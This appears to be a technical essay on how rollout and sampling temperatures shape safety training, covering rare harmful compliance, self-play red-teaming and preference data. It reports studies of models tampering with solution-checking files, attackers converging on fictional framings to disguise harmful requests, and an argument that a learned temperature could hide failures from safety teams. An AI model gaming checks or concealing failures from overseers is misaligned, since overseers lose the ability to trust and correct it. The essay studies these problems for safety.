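The table leaves out nonsense tokens, a serious omission at high temperatures. Suppose every step of a 100-token answer has the tail from the earlier example, with 50,000 nonsense tokens each 20 logits behind refusal. About 99% of answers contain no nonsense token at *T* = 1, and about 75% contain none at *T* = 1.2. At *T* = 1.5, only about one answer in 2,000 contains none. The 2,500 mixed groups in the bottom row would then consist almost entirely of broken text, and the contrast within them would have little to do with compliance.

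The effect of training on such a batch depends on how the grader scores broken text. If the grader marks it as a failure, the model mainly learns to be coherent at high temperature. If the grader marks it as harmless because nobody could follow the instructions in it, training rewards the model for producing broken text. Either way, the developer isn't penalising the answers that users would get.

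Real models vary widely in how high a sampling temperature they tolerate. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on competition mathematics at *T* = 1.5 after GRPO training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.4% and a 32-billion-parameter one scored 25.2%. The larger model scored 81.2% at *T* = 1, and 80.8% at *T* = 1.5 when trained with a different method. A developer can sample the model at a few temperatures before training to find where its text becomes incoherent, rather than rely on a general rule.

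Top-p or min-p would remove much of the nonsense, but might remove the rare failure too. A more selective approach is to raise the temperature only for some prompts. In *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) first sample a normal group. If no answer solves the problem, they sample a larger group at a higher temperature and train only on its above-average answers. They were looking for rare successes on reasoning problems. To find rare safety failures, one would have to resample the prompts whose answers were all acceptable, and keep the failures. This would save much less work than in their setting, because at *T* = 0.7 more than 99% of the groups in the running example contain only acceptable answers and would need resampling.

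Penalising failures sampled at high temperature may also make the model's output less varied. In the experiments behind SCOPE-RL, Wang and colleagues added a small number of high-temperature samples to each batch of mathematics answers. Training on the correct ones kept the model's output varied, but penalising the wrong ones made it lose variety faster than ordinary GRPO did. If this carries over to safety training, penalising high-temperature failures would leave fewer failures to find in later batches.

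### Training at one temperature, deploying at another

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that when the rollout temperature isn't 1, the samples come from a different distribution than the model's own. The consequences depend on a detail of the training software.

Suppose the software samples at *T* = 1.5 but computes the update as if the answers came from the model at *T* = 1. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average push against compliance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), with *p* taken at the rollout temperature, which makes it about seven times as strong as with rollouts at *T* = 1. Other software reweights each answer by how likely it would have been at *T* = 1. Failures still turn up in more groups, but each counts for about a seventh as much, so the average push is the same as with rollouts at *T* = 1. The higher temperature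 then makes the signal steadier from batch to batch. Two developers who both report "rollouts at 1.5" may therefore be training rather differently.

The larger mismatch is with deployment. With two options, the log-odds scale with 1/*T*. If a failure has odds *o* at the training temperature, its odds at the deployment temperature are

$$o^{\,T_{\text{train}}/T_{\text{deploy}}}$$

Suppose a developer trains until the failure rate, measured at the rollout temperature, is one in 1,000, and then serves the model at *T* = 1. Users will see the failure about once in 127 answers if the rollouts were at 0.7, but about once in 32,000 if they were at 1.5, even though both training logs would show the same failure rate.

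Deploying a model at a lower temperature than it was trained at makes unlikely failures rarer but likely ones more common. In a choice between two outputs, a failure with a 10% chance at *T* = 1 has a 1.2% chance at *T* = 0.5. A failure with a 60% chance at *T* = 1 has a 69% chance at *T* = 0.5, and greedy decoding produces it every time. A company that lowers the temperature as a precaution therefore makes its model worse on prompts where the failure was already the more likely output.

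*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models cheat at different temperatures in a test environment where they can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the files that check the solution. One model, trained first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, cheated in 85.0% of its answers at *T* = 1 and in 96.3% under greedy decoding. The cheating rate of another model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, hardly changed with temperature. *Countdown-Code* attributes the difference to the first model having concentrated on a single way of cheating. The second model may also have been more likely to cheat than not on some puzzles and less likely on others, so that lowering the temperature raised the cheating rate on the first group, lowered it on the second, and left the average about the same. An overall rate can't distinguish these explanations, which is a reason to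 record failure rates for each prompt.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning, at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and found that its harmfulness scores did not rise with temperature. The arithmetic can still hold, because average scores detect rare failures poorly. In the running example, the failure rate rises more than 50-fold between 0.6 and 1.0, yet a test with a few hundred answers would probably show few or no failures at either setting.

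Training can also fit a model to the temperature of its rollouts. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model of Zhou and colleagues was more accurate at *T* = 0.1 (52.4%) than at *T* = 1 (32.8%). After GRPO with eight answers per prompt, sampled at *T* = 1, it was more accurate at *T* = 1 (73.8%) than at *T* = 0.1 (66.8%). But with 16 answers per prompt, the model did best at around *T* = 0.6, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored about the same anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Still, a trained model may behave differently at the temperature users get than at its rollout temperature.

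### What experiments have varied

Few studies vary the rollout temperature and measure the effect on safety or reward hacking. The closest is *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which rewarded a model according to the entropy of its own tokens instead of checking its programs. This reward is easy to exploit, and the model ended up giving degenerate short responses at all three rollout temperatures (0.8, 1.0 and 1.2). The range was narrow and the reward was broken at every setting, so the experiment is weak evidence about how temperature affects rare failures under a reasonable reward.

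Most other work that varies rollout temperature is about mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 by their effect on reward and competition scores. Dang and colleagues built a method that adjusts the temperature during training and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Studies that measure harm tend to keep the temperature fixed. Chen and colleagues used 0.7, and Eshuijs and colleagues used 1.0.

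The claim that rollout temperature decides which safety failures training can remove therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic. The part about sampling is hard to dispute, since training can't directly penalise an answer that never appears. It is unknown how much this matters once generalisation is taken into account. A fairly cheap experiment would help. It would train several copies of one model with the same prompts and reward at rollout temperatures of, say, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, then draw thousands of answers per prompt from each copy at the deployed settings, including on prompts that none of them trained on.

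## Setting the temperature over a training run

The same rollout temperature can have a different effect at the end of a run than at the start, because training changes the model's logits. The odds of sampling one answer over another depend on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. If training widens refusal's lead over compliance from 6 logits to 12, sampling at *T* = 1 gives the same odds that *T* = 0.5 gave before training, and compliance drops from one answer in 400 to one in 163,000. To keep it at one in 400, the developer would have to raise the temperature in proportion to the lead, to 1.33 at 8 logits and 1.67 at 10.

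Raising the temperature late in a run can restore some variety, but it can't restore the earlier model, because training widens some gaps between logits more than others. A higher temperature would cancel the change exactly only if every gap had widened by the same factor. Suppose refusal's lead over compliance grows from 6 to 10 logits while the 50,000 nonsense tokens of the earlier example stay 20 logits behind refusal. At *T* = 1.67, compliance is nearly back to its old rate, but nonsense now has 23% of the probability at every step, up from 0.01%.

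### Why reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs

Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, explain it using an answer's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a group of *G* answers with advantages *A_i* and surprisals *s_i*, a small update in their simplified model changes the entropy at a rate of

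$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

where *s̄* is the group's average surprisal. Entropy therefore falls when the better answers are also the likelier ones, which they tend to be even before reinforcement learning starts.

Suppressing a rare failure is an extreme case. In the earlier group of 16 answers with one failure, the failure has an advantage of −3.87 and a surprisal of 6 (in natural logarithms), while the refusals have surprisals near 0. The formula gives −1.45, and 94% of that comes from the failure. Safety training that works will therefore lower entropy, so falling entropy isn't a fault in itself. But other failures may also become too rare to sample before training has dealt with them.

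Changing the sampling temperature doesn't stop entropy from falling during training. In the SCOPE-RL experiments, Wang and colleagues ran GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at several temperatures, and entropy fell steadily at all of them. *EEPO* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its entropy within the first few training steps. The model's accuracy kept rising on test questions like those in training but fell on problems from a different competition.

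### From Llama 2 to learned temperatures

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, reports that the best sampling temperature shifted during RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), where a model of people's preferences scores the answers. The developers drew up to 100 answers per prompt at various temperatures and kept the one with the highest score. For the RLHF model, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 answers. Poor answers didn't affect the result, because only the best one counted. Red teaming is similar in that a tester needs only one failure, though Llama 2's developers were looking for the best answers, not the worst.

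*Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024) adjusted the temperature between rounds of training a language model to design biological sequences. The default temperatures ranged from 0.6 to 1.6. If pairs of sequences from the last round differed on average at fewer than 7.5% of positions, every temperature went up by 0.6. If they differed at between 7.5% and 10%, every temperature went up by 0.4.

More recent methods learn the temperature from the reward. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, added a small network that takes the model's internal state at each token and decides whether to change the temperature, and to what value between 0.6 and 1.5. Choices that lead to correct answers become more likely. They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems, with eight answers per group, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks:

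| Temperature | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 22.4% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 39.6% |
| Falling from 1.2 to 0.1 within each answer | 29.4% | 39.7% |
| Learned, one value for a whole answer | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| Learned, adjustable at each token | 30.5% | 40.9% |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 adds as much as 2 points, and the learned token-level policy adds about 1 more. But each method kept its own temperature strategy during testing, so the table doesn't separate the effect of better training from the effect of better sampling at test time.

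Dang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every model at *T* = 1. Their method, the whole-answer one in the table, picks one temperature for each training step. Any finished answer has a temperature at which it would have been most likely, and the method moves towards the temperatures that favour above-average answers and away from those that favour below-average ones. It needs no extra rollouts. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five mathematics benchmarks, fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 gave 42.0%, 41.6% and 42.6%, and the learned temperature gave 44.5%. A steady rise from 0.9 to 1.5 gave 42.8%, but it had the lowest share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts (59.7%, against 60.8% to 62.1% for the fixed temperatures).

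That is decent evidence that a learned temperature can help, but the method has its own settings that need tuning. When Dang and colleagues made the learned temperature respond more slowly to new results, the score fell to 41.6%, the same as with the worst fixed temperature. In the comparison by Zhou, Li and colleagues, the method did worse than a fixed temperature of 1.2 on both models.

The experiments also give conflicting evidence on which way the temperature should move. In the runs by Dang and colleagues, it settled near 1.3 after a warm-up and then drifted down. The policy of Zhou, Li and colleagues raised the temperature, lowered it and then raised it again late in training.

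*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding models did best with a low temperature followed by a high one. The paper measures diversity as the share of four-token sequences that were unique across eight answers to the same problem. Runs at different temperatures ended up with similar diversity, but a run that started below that common level kept losing diversity and failed. A temperature of 0.6, which had long been a standard choice, could cause this failure. Newer Qwen3 models trained stably even at 1.8.

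They also found that a model tolerates higher temperatures as training goes on. This makes sense because a given temperature adds less randomness once the gaps between token scores have widened. Gradual temperature changes, even over a few steps, could irreversibly alter diversity, so they kept the temperature constant within each stage and changed it only between stages. Their full method scored 37.7% on a coding benchmark with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 35.9% for a strong baseline. The method also changed how training handled over-long answers, so the gain isn't due to temperature alone.

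### Other ways to keep variety

*EEPO* compares higher temperature with several alternatives. An entropy bonus adds a reward for spreading probability over more tokens. Looser clipping raises a limit that GRPO puts on how far one update can increase a token's probability. The paper's own method samples half of each group, temporarily makes those answers less likely, and then samples the other half. Average accuracy on four or five mathematics benchmarks, with each alternative at its best setting, was:

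| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 21.0% | 17.6% | 34.7% |
| Higher temperature | 21.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% |
| Entropy bonus | 23.9% | 19.6% | 35.9% |
| Looser clipping | 22.9% | 19.5% | 32.7% |
| More rollouts | 23.2% | 18.9% | 35.1% |
| EEPO | 26.1% | 23.4% | 38.3% |

Higher temperature raised scores by only half a point on each model. One extra solution on the 2024 AIME, a benchmark with 30 problems, moves a four-benchmark average by 0.8 points. Accuracy peaked near *T* = 1.2 and dropped sharply at 1.5. Higher temperatures also made training the largest model about 30% slower because its answers got longer.

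Wang and colleagues got 51.6% without an entropy bonus and 51.7% with a small one, but a bonus five times as large lowered the score to 47.2%. Clipping showed much the same pattern. Their own method moves entropy toward a target by adding a few correct answers sampled at a higher temperature (up to 1.2) when entropy is too low, or at a lower temperature (down to 0.8) when it is too high. This method scored 54.8%, and performance was best at a moderate level of entropy.

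Another option is to use two temperatures at once. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TGRL*, split each group into a low-temperature half and a high-temperature half and use the difference in reward as an extra training signal. They matched the accuracy of strong baselines up to 36% faster, with no additional rollouts. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) instead trains the model to reproduce its own higher-temperature behaviour and then resumes reinforcement learning, which worked better than sampling at a higher temperature alone. In safety training, this second method would also put any failures it makes more likely into the weights.

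Some models may gain little from a higher temperature once training is over. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) drew up to 16 answers per problem at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and counted the problems solved at least once. A higher temperature helped two earlier reasoning models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It did little for recent reasoning models such as MiMo-7B-RL, and it hurt Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose top token typically has over 90% of the probability. They blame reinforcement learning, but QwQ-32B, one of the earlier models that benefited, was also trained with it, so the amount or kind of training must matter. They didn't report temperatures above 0.6, which they warn can cause endless looping. They also measured correct answers, not rare failures, which may still increase at a higher temperature even if the model solves no more problems.

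### Recording the right probabilities

Any temperature other than 1 creates a chance for a bookkeeping error. Training systems commonly use one program, such as vLLM, to generate answers and another to update the weights. The first program records the probability of each token it samples. The second computes an importance ratio for each token:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability under the model being trained}}{\text{probability with which the sampler drew the token}}$$

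The reweighting mentioned in the previous section multiplies each token's update by this ratio. It fails if the recorded probability isn't the one the sampler used.

Suppose that token A has a probability of 0.9 at *T* = 1 and token B has 0.1. At *T* = 2, their odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. The developer samples at *T* = 2 but wants to train the model as it behaves at *T* = 1:

| | Token A | Token B |
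|---|---|---|
| Probability at *T* = 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability at *T* = 2, used for sampling | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correct ratio | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Ratio if the software records the *T* = 1 probabilities | 1 | 1 |

With the correct ratios, B's influence is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which is its share at *T* = 1. With the wrong ones, it is 0.25, or 2.5 times what it should be. The batch looks on-policy because every ratio is 1, but the samples came from a different distribution. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, warns that vLLM makes this mistake easy. vLLM's default setting, `raw_logprobs`, records probabilities before applying temperature, while `processed_logprobs` records the ones used for sampling.

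Mixing the temperatures the other way round is also wrong. If the updating program uses *T* = 2 and the recorded values are for *T* = 1, the ratios are 0.83 for A and 2.5 for B. GRPO often limits ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, but it doesn't apply the upper limit to penalties. So B has no effect on the update if it was a good choice, but is penalised 2.5 times as hard as it should be if it was a bad one.

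Two arrangements are consistent. The developer can use *T* = 2 in both programs, which trains the model to do well at *T* = 2. Alternatively, the developer can keep the updating program at *T* = 1 and record the true sampling probabilities. Zhou, Li and colleagues used the first arrangement with a temperature that varied from token to token, so they stored every temperature and reused it when recomputing the probabilities.

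Comparing the average surprisal of the sampled tokens with the average entropy of the recorded distributions reveals the error in the table. The two should match if the tokens were sampled from the recorded probabilities. In the example, the average surprisal is 0.65, but the entropy at *T* = 1 is 0.33. The average ratio doesn't reveal the error, because it is 1 either way.

Mismatches from sources other than temperature can also ruin a run. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rollouts generated at lower numerical precision. By iteration 30, ordinary GRPO had made the model worse than it was before training on all five benchmarks.

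The sampler can also lag behind the model being trained, because copying new weights into it takes time. Pan tested a deliberately long lag of 192 training steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with correctly recorded probabilities. At a sampling temperature of 1, all three runs climbed to about 81% on school mathematics problems, collapsed just before the sampler received new weights, and ended between 47% and 61%. At 0.8, all three runs were stable and ended near 85%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 didn't help further.

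Lowering the temperature therefore makes training more stable but exposes fewer failures. At a temperature of 0.8, compliance in the refuse-or-comply example drops from one answer in 400 to about one in 1,800. Pan also tried raising the temperature when groups stopped containing a mix of scores, and the run collapsed. A developer who samples at a higher temperature to find failures probably needs to update the sampler more often.

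### Choosing a method for exposing failures

The experiments in this section mostly measure accuracy in mathematics and coding, so the temperature that works best in them may not be the best for exposing harmful behaviour.

Learning the temperature from reward might even hide failures from a safety team. In the refuse-or-comply example, refusals score better than compliance and are most likely at low temperatures, so the method of Dang and colleagues would lower the temperature. The token-level policy could learn to do the same only at the tokens that decide between refusing and complying. The reward would rise, and the failure would disappear from the rollouts but remain in the weights. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from how both methods assign credit. One fix would be to reward the temperature policy for finding failures and the model for avoiding them.

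The entropy bonus is also a poor fit because it makes the model itself more varied, sometimes in its unsafe answers too (see the previous section). It makes more sense when the main worry is that the model will settle too early on one kind of acceptable answer.

Using more rollouts is the cleanest choice because it leaves the sampling distribution alone, adds no nonsense and needs no correction, but the compute grows in proportion. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 multiplies the failure rate in the running example by 2.7. With 100-token answers, about a quarter of the samples would contain nonsense, which leaves roughly twice as many readable failures as before. Getting the same number at *T* = 1 would take twice the rollouts. If a higher temperature slows training by 30%, as in *EEPO*, it takes less compute than doubling the rollouts. The 30% figure may not apply here, since refusals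 are short and may not get longer in the way that mathematical reasoning does.

A fixed temperature is the easiest to report and reproduce, and a reasonable default for a short run. For a long run, it seems better to use two or three stages, each at a constant temperature, raising it once mixed groups become scarce and checking that the text is still readable. A good compromise is to split each group, with half the answers sampled at the deployed temperature, so that the developer can see what users would get, and half at a higher one. The developer would need to record the temperature of each answer.

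### What to log

1. **The failure rate at a fixed temperature.** Test the same prompts at the deployed settings throughout the run. Otherwise, a switch from *T* = 1 to *T* = 1.2 looks like a sudden worsening of the model.
2. **The share of groups with mixed scores.** If it falls while the failure rate on the test prompts stays the same, the rollouts no longer contain enough failures to learn from.
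3. **Entropy and the diversity of answers, separately for successes and failures.** *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that it matters where entropy falls and which behaviour disappears. A single average can't distinguish a model that has stopped complying from one that has merely settled on one way of phrasing its refusals.
4. **The average surprisal of sampled tokens, next to the average entropy.** A gap between them suggests that the software is recording the wrong probabilities.
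5. **The effective sample size.** Fakoor and colleagues compute this as the squared average of the importance ratios divided by the average of their squares. It is 1 when all the ratios are equal and falls when a few dominate. The wrong ratios in the two-token example give a perfect 1 while the correct ones give 0.89, so this number is useful only after the surprisal check has passed.
6. **The divergence between the sampler and the model being trained.** In Pan's three collapsed runs at *T* = 1, it passed one nat per token 5 to 20 steps before the worst of the drop. Accuracy gave less warning, because it had looked healthy for the first 150 steps.
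7. **Answer length and the share of answers that hit the length limit.** In two of Pan's failed runs with a larger model, 84% to 95% of answers ran to the limit, even at times when accuracy under greedy decoding looked normal.

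## Choosing temperatures for self-play and preference data

In the previous two sections, a single model answered prompts from a fixed list. Self-play safety training adds an attacker that writes the prompts, so it has two sampling temperatures to set. The attacker's temperature governs which prompts the defender faces, and the defender's governs which answers it gives to each one.

### What each combination misses

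Suppose the attacker can send a plain harmful request or a disguised one, and the plain one leads by 3 logits. The defender is the model from the refuse-or-comply example, so on the plain request refusal leads by 6 logits. On the disguised request, compliance leads by 1. In 1,000 exchanges, the expected number of harmful answers is:

| | Defender greedy | Defender at *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker greedy** | None | 2 or 3, all to the plain request |
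| **Attacker at *T* = 1** | 47, all to the disguised request | About 35 to the disguised request and 2 to the plain one |

A greedy attacker never tries the disguise. A greedy defender always refuses the plain request, though sampling would occasionally produce compliance, and it always complies with the disguised request, though users at *T* = 1 would see compliance only 73% of the time. A rare answer to a rare prompt can appear only if both models sample. If refusal also led by 6 logits on the disguised request, sampling would produce a disguised request followed by compliance about once in 8,500 exchanges.

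The defender's temperature also affects what the attacker learns. Suppose a new wording cuts refusal's lead from 6 logits to 2. At *T* = 1, the defender now complies 12% of the time, so the attacker sometimes gets a reward for partial progress. A greedy defender still refuses every time, so the attacker gets no reward until compliance becomes the top answer. However, sampling adds noise, because a good attack can fail by chance. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) defines an attack's reward as the average toxicity of the target's sampled answers, which removes this noise if there are enough samples per attack.

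### One round of self-play

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model in both roles. A round goes like this:

1. The software picks seed prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. It sends some straight to the defender and the rest to the attacker.
2. The attacker reasons privately, then rewrites its seed. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a benign one look suspicious. The attacker's temperature enters here.
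3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. The defender's temperature enters here.
4. A judge model labels the prompt as harmful or not, and the answer as harmful or not and as a refusal or not.
5. The defender scores well for safe answers and for refusing only harmful prompts. The attacker gets the opposite score, plus a reward for keeping the seed's original intent.
6. The reinforcement learning update changes the shared weights, after normalising the scores separately for each role.

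Both roles sampled at *T* = 1 during training, but Liu and colleagues ran their safety tests at *T* = 0. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the share of harmful answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. That is a large improvement in the model's greedy answers, but the tests don't measure how often the trained model fails when it samples.

They also prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither role can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. For a defender that samples its answers, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. A harmful answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. If the safe answers averaged 0.5, up to a third of all answers could be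 harmful without making the average negative. So reaching an equilibrium wouldn't rule out rare failures.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that sharing weights between the two roles entangles their objectives and can, for example, lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks, so it trains a separate model for each role. Roles that share weights can still use different temperatures, however, because the software can set the temperature for each request.

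*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also trained two models, both with GRPO. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained the attacker with GRPO but the defender on preference pairs.

| Experiment | Models | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One, shared | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Two | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1 |
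| Tava | Two | *T* = 1 | Greedy |

None of these experiments varied either temperature, so any argument for a particular pair of values relies on calculations like those in the two-by-two table.

Tava's defender decodes greedily, which puts the experiment in the bottom left cell. Each pair from a successful attack favours a short refusal over the harmful answer the defender just gave, so the defender learns to drop harmful answers that were its top choice. Harmful answers that it would give once in 400 samples never enter the data. The other pairs use harmless requests and favour an ordinary answer over a refusal, so that the defender keeps answering such requests.

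For each harmful objective, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the whole exchange eight times, with a new attack each time, and compared the eight scores. A defender's answer can therefore score above the average either because it was better or because it faced a weaker attack. Drawing several answers to the same attack would separate these two effects, but it would mean trying fewer attacks.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

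At *T* = 1 an untrained attacker writes fairly varied prompts, but the variety doesn't last. Tava measured it by embedding the attacks (turning each into a vector that represents its meaning) and taking the average distance between attacks written for the same harmful request. After 24 attacker updates, three runs had kept 61% to 63% of the original spread. Meanwhile the attacker had become far more successful:

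| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of attacks, relative to the untrained attacker | 1 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Pairs of attacks that are near-duplicates | 0–4.5% | 13–21% |
| Successful attacks that use a hypothetical or fictional framing | 14% | 63% |
| Requests on which the first attack succeeds | 0–4% | 58–85% |

(The attacks also got longer, which by itself reduces the measured distance. With a rough correction for length, the attackers kept 68% to 72%.)

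A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), investigated why the attacks became less diverse. The most likely cause is the reward, which counted only success. In all 72 updates from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so each update pushed the attacker towards a narrower set. New attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the others, which reinforced the narrowing.

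Training the defender at the same time delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a frozen defender had kept 50% of its spread, while one facing a learning defender had kept 89%. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. There was only one run of each kind, and the two had already diverged before the first defender update, so some of the gap at 12 updates may be due to chance.

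Liu and colleagues got a more encouraging result. In self-play, where the defender trained alongside the attacker, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. One plausible reason the results differ is that their defender's win rate rose and the attacker's fell, so repeating an old tactic stopped working. In Tava's follow-up, attacks still succeeded more than half the time at the end of the co-trained run, so there was little pressure on the attacker to change tactics.

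### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore variety

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 attacker to draw toxic text out of several target models. An attacker rewarded only for toxicity soon repeats a few prompts that work, so they added a bonus for randomness (the entropy bonus of the previous section) and two novelty rewards. One penalises word sequences that overlap with earlier prompts, and the other penalises similarity in meaning to those prompts.

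They compared this with ordinary training at *T* = 0.7 and at higher temperatures, up to 2.0. Higher temperatures made the prompts more diverse, but novelty rewards increased diversity much more, even with the attacker sampling at only 0.7. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved diversity of meaning but not of wording.

Hong and colleagues explain that random sampling does not depend on earlier draws. An attacker that chooses evenly among four very different attacks has 2 bits of entropy. After 10,000 draws, it still has 2 bits and has found only those four attacks. A novelty reward shrinks each time the attacker repeats itself, which pushes it towards a fifth. Hong and colleagues conclude that greater diversity alone adds little coverage. Their reasoning is sound, but they measured only diversity. Measuring coverage would require a list of all the prompts that work, which nobody has.

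Their best-known result, a set of 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama 2's chat model, also needs some caution. The model had produced no toxic replies on a standard test set. But in one of their published examples, the classifier gives an 85% chance of toxicity to a reply that merely calls a question about children and parents incoherent. Some of the 196 are presumably classifier mistakes, and a novelty reward will reinforce prompts that trigger such mistakes as readily as prompts that trigger real failures.

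Bullwinkel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about randomness with a stronger attacker. They trained three copies of the attacker for 200 steps each, one with an entropy bonus, one with a method that keeps entropy steady, and one with neither. The bonus raised token entropy from 1.02 to 1.60 and the distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34, but attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. When they read the attacks, they found that the surface framing varied more but the attacks still put the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. The method that keeps entropy steady changed almost nothing, and a stronger bonus made the text incoherent.

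Other work changes the attacker's objective. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) first has a language model generate many different attack goals, each with its own reward, and then rewards the attacker for differing from its own past attempts. *Stable-GFlowNet* trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If two prompts had rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, an attacker that maximises reward would always use the first, while a proportional one would use the first 53% of the time and the second 47%. But a thousand poor prompts with rewards of 0.01 each would together make up 85% of the proportional attacker's attempts. Raising every reward to a high enough power before rescaling would fix this. The power would act exactly like 1/*T*, applied to whole prompts instead of tokens.

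### Temperature in preference pairs

Preference data consists of two or more answers to the same prompt, ranked by a person or a model. In a common recipe, the developer samples several answers from the current model, scores them, and pairs the best (the chosen answer, *y_w*) with the worst (the rejected answer, *y_l*). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

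where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy, σ is the logistic function and β sets how far the model may move from the copy.

If the two answers are identical, the terms in the brackets cancel whatever the weights are, and the model learns nothing from the pair. Low temperatures produce many such pairs, as well as pairs that differ only in trivial wording, where the ranking is mostly noise. In the refuse-or-comply example, five answers include both a refusal and a compliance 0.1% of the time at *T* = 0.7, 1.2% at *T* = 1 and 8.7% at *T* = 1.5.

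At high temperatures, the rejected answer is often broken text that users would never see. Choosing the worst of several answers makes this much more likely. In the earlier example with nonsense tokens, about a quarter of 100-token answers contain some nonsense at *T* = 1.2. Among five answers, there is a 76% chance that at least one contains nonsense, and if the scorer ranks nonsense last, such an answer becomes the rejected one. The model then gets better at avoiding nonsense, while a harmful but fluent answer in the same batch isn't penalized. This may partly explain why, in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), pairing the best answer with the worst stopped improving models as the number of samples grew.

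Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measured the trade-off directly. A stronger model wrote the first few tokens of each answer, and Gemma-2-9B completed it at one of four temperatures:

| Temperature | Consistency with the model | Score gap within pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
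| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

Consistency is close to 1 when the answers are typical of what the model would write. As the temperature rises, the two answers in a pair differ more but become less typical, and the win rate peaks at an intermediate temperature of 0.7. The win rate varies by less than 2 points across temperatures, so this peak could easily be chance.

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) also found that lowering the temperature helps only up to a point, though with a different threshold. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, lowering it to about 0.9 helped because the rejected answers became harder to tell from the chosen ones. Below that, the answers became nearly identical and training got worse. The threshold varied between models, so a temperature that works for one model can be too low for another, even within the same family.

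Both studies judged models by general helpfulness. The best temperature for removing rare harmful answers may well be different, and common settings look poor for that purpose. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) sampled five answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.8. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) sampled two at 0.7, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50. In a choice between two tokens, if the software applies temperature first, the second paper's settings exclude any failure that users at *T* = 1 would see less than about 18% of the time. That is harmless for training a helpful assistant, which was the purpose, but a safety team using the same settings would miss most of the failures it was looking for.

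### Choosing the settings

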